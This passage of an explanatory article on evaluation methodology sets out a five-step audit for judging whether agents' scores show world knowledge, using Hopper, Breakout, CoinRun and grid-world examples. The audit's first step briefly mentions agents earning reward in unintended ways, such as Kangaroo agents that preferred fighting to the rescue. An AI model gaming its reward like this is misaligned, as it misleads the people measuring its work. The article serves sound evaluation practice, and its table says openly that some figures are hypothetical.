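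To test whether the rule for ending an episode caused the difference between the Gym and DeepMind versions, the researchers removed it from the Gym version. MBPO did worse, but the scores of SAC and ALM hardly changed, so the rule explains only part of the difference. Learning a model was not the cause, since TD-MPC2 also learns one and does well in the DeepMind version.

Reward-free learning depended on the environment too. DIAYN, which learns by developing behaviours it can tell apart, originally produced various kinds of movement in Hopper. In the DeepMind version, it mostly learned different ways of lying or standing still. Episodes there did not end early, so holding different still poses was an easy way to make behaviours distinct.

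### An audit in five steps

The following steps can be used to check a claim that a score shows world knowledge.

1. **Find out what earned reward.** Compare what the agent was trained to do with what the score counts. If they are the same, the score is evidence of skill at that task. Check whether the agent could earn the points in an unintended way, like the *Kangaroo* agents that preferred fighting to the rescue.
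2. **List what changed between training and test.** It may be nothing, the starting arrangement, the goal, the rules or only the appearance. The claim should not go beyond what changed.
3. **Score simple agents on the same test.** Include one that acts at random and one that repeats whatever worked in training. Give them as many steps as the agent under test.
4. **Measure what the agent knew beforehand.** Run it again with little or no chance to learn, as Epoch AI does, and look for published guides to the environment.
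5. **Count the runs.** A claim about one trained agent requires many test episodes. A claim about a learning method also requires several training runs and, as Hopper shows, more than one environment.

Following this order saves work. For example, if nothing changed between training and test, more runs will make the score more precise but will not make it evidence of general knowledge.

A promising result can still fail at the last step. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* reports a study in which language models improved the harnesses that agents use in ARC-AGI-3. Over 2,025 evaluations, the average gain on unfamiliar games was 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.44 to 7.35, so the true effect could be zero.

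A low score needs another check, because an agent may know the rules but use them badly. *Dual Exam* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose actions and a video model, Seedance 2.5, generated the resulting observations. The two models completed none of the 150 tasks, and the result could not show which model caused the failures. *Dual Exam* then tested agents in environments with fixed responses, and world models on fixed sequences of actions.

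### Three claims put to the test

The table applies the audit to three hypothetical claims. The tested agents' scores and all the reward-free figures are invented, but the baselines for *Breakout* and CoinRun are real.

| | Fixed Atari score | Held-out Procgen levels | Reward-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An agent that scores 400 on *Breakout* knows how balls bounce | An agent that scores 9.0 on its training levels of CoinRun and 8.5 on new ones knows how the game works | A language model that scores 60% in unfamiliar grid worlds learns how a world works by exploring it |
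| What earned reward | Points, in training and test | Reaching the coin, in training and test | Nothing during exploration |
| What changed | Nothing | The levels | The task, and sometimes a rule |
| Simple agents | 1.7 for random play; sticky actions defeat memorised moves | 3.3 for random play; 5 for an agent trained without seeing the screen | 25% for random play |
| Earlier knowledge | None, since the network was new | None, since the network was new | 30% without exploration |
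| Runs | Five training runs, with scores from 350 to 450 | Three training runs, each tested on 1,000 new levels | One run of 129 tasks |

The *Breakout* result shows at most that this learning method reliably produces a policy that responds to the screen and scores about 400 in the standard game. That policy might depend on details such as the colour of the ball, as the agents that failed with a red paddle and ball did. To support a claim that the agent knows how the ball bounces, the tester would need to change those details or set new goals, such as hitting a particular brick.

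The CoinRun result supports the broader conclusion that the agent has learned a way of playing that works on new levels from the same generator. The agent also did much better than one that could not see the screen, so it must be using the picture. But it may have learned only to run to the far end of the level, like the agents that ignored the moved coin, and its score does not show that it could cope with changed rules.

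The reward-free result comes closest to supporting its claim. Reward could not have taught the model the tasks, and exploration raised its score from 30% to 60%. With 129 tasks, each score has a standard error of about four points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a 30-point gain. The strongest conclusion is that, by exploring, this model with this harness learned things about these worlds that helped it with these tasks. The 30% it scored without exploration came from guessing, general skill or what it already knew.

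The model might still fail at a kind of question the test left out, as the taxi model did when it met a detour. A tester could use the compression test to look for such gaps, by having the agent reach the same state of a grid world by two different routes and then asking it the same questions about what can happen next. Different answers would suggest that the agent represents that world inconsistently, even if most of its answers were right.
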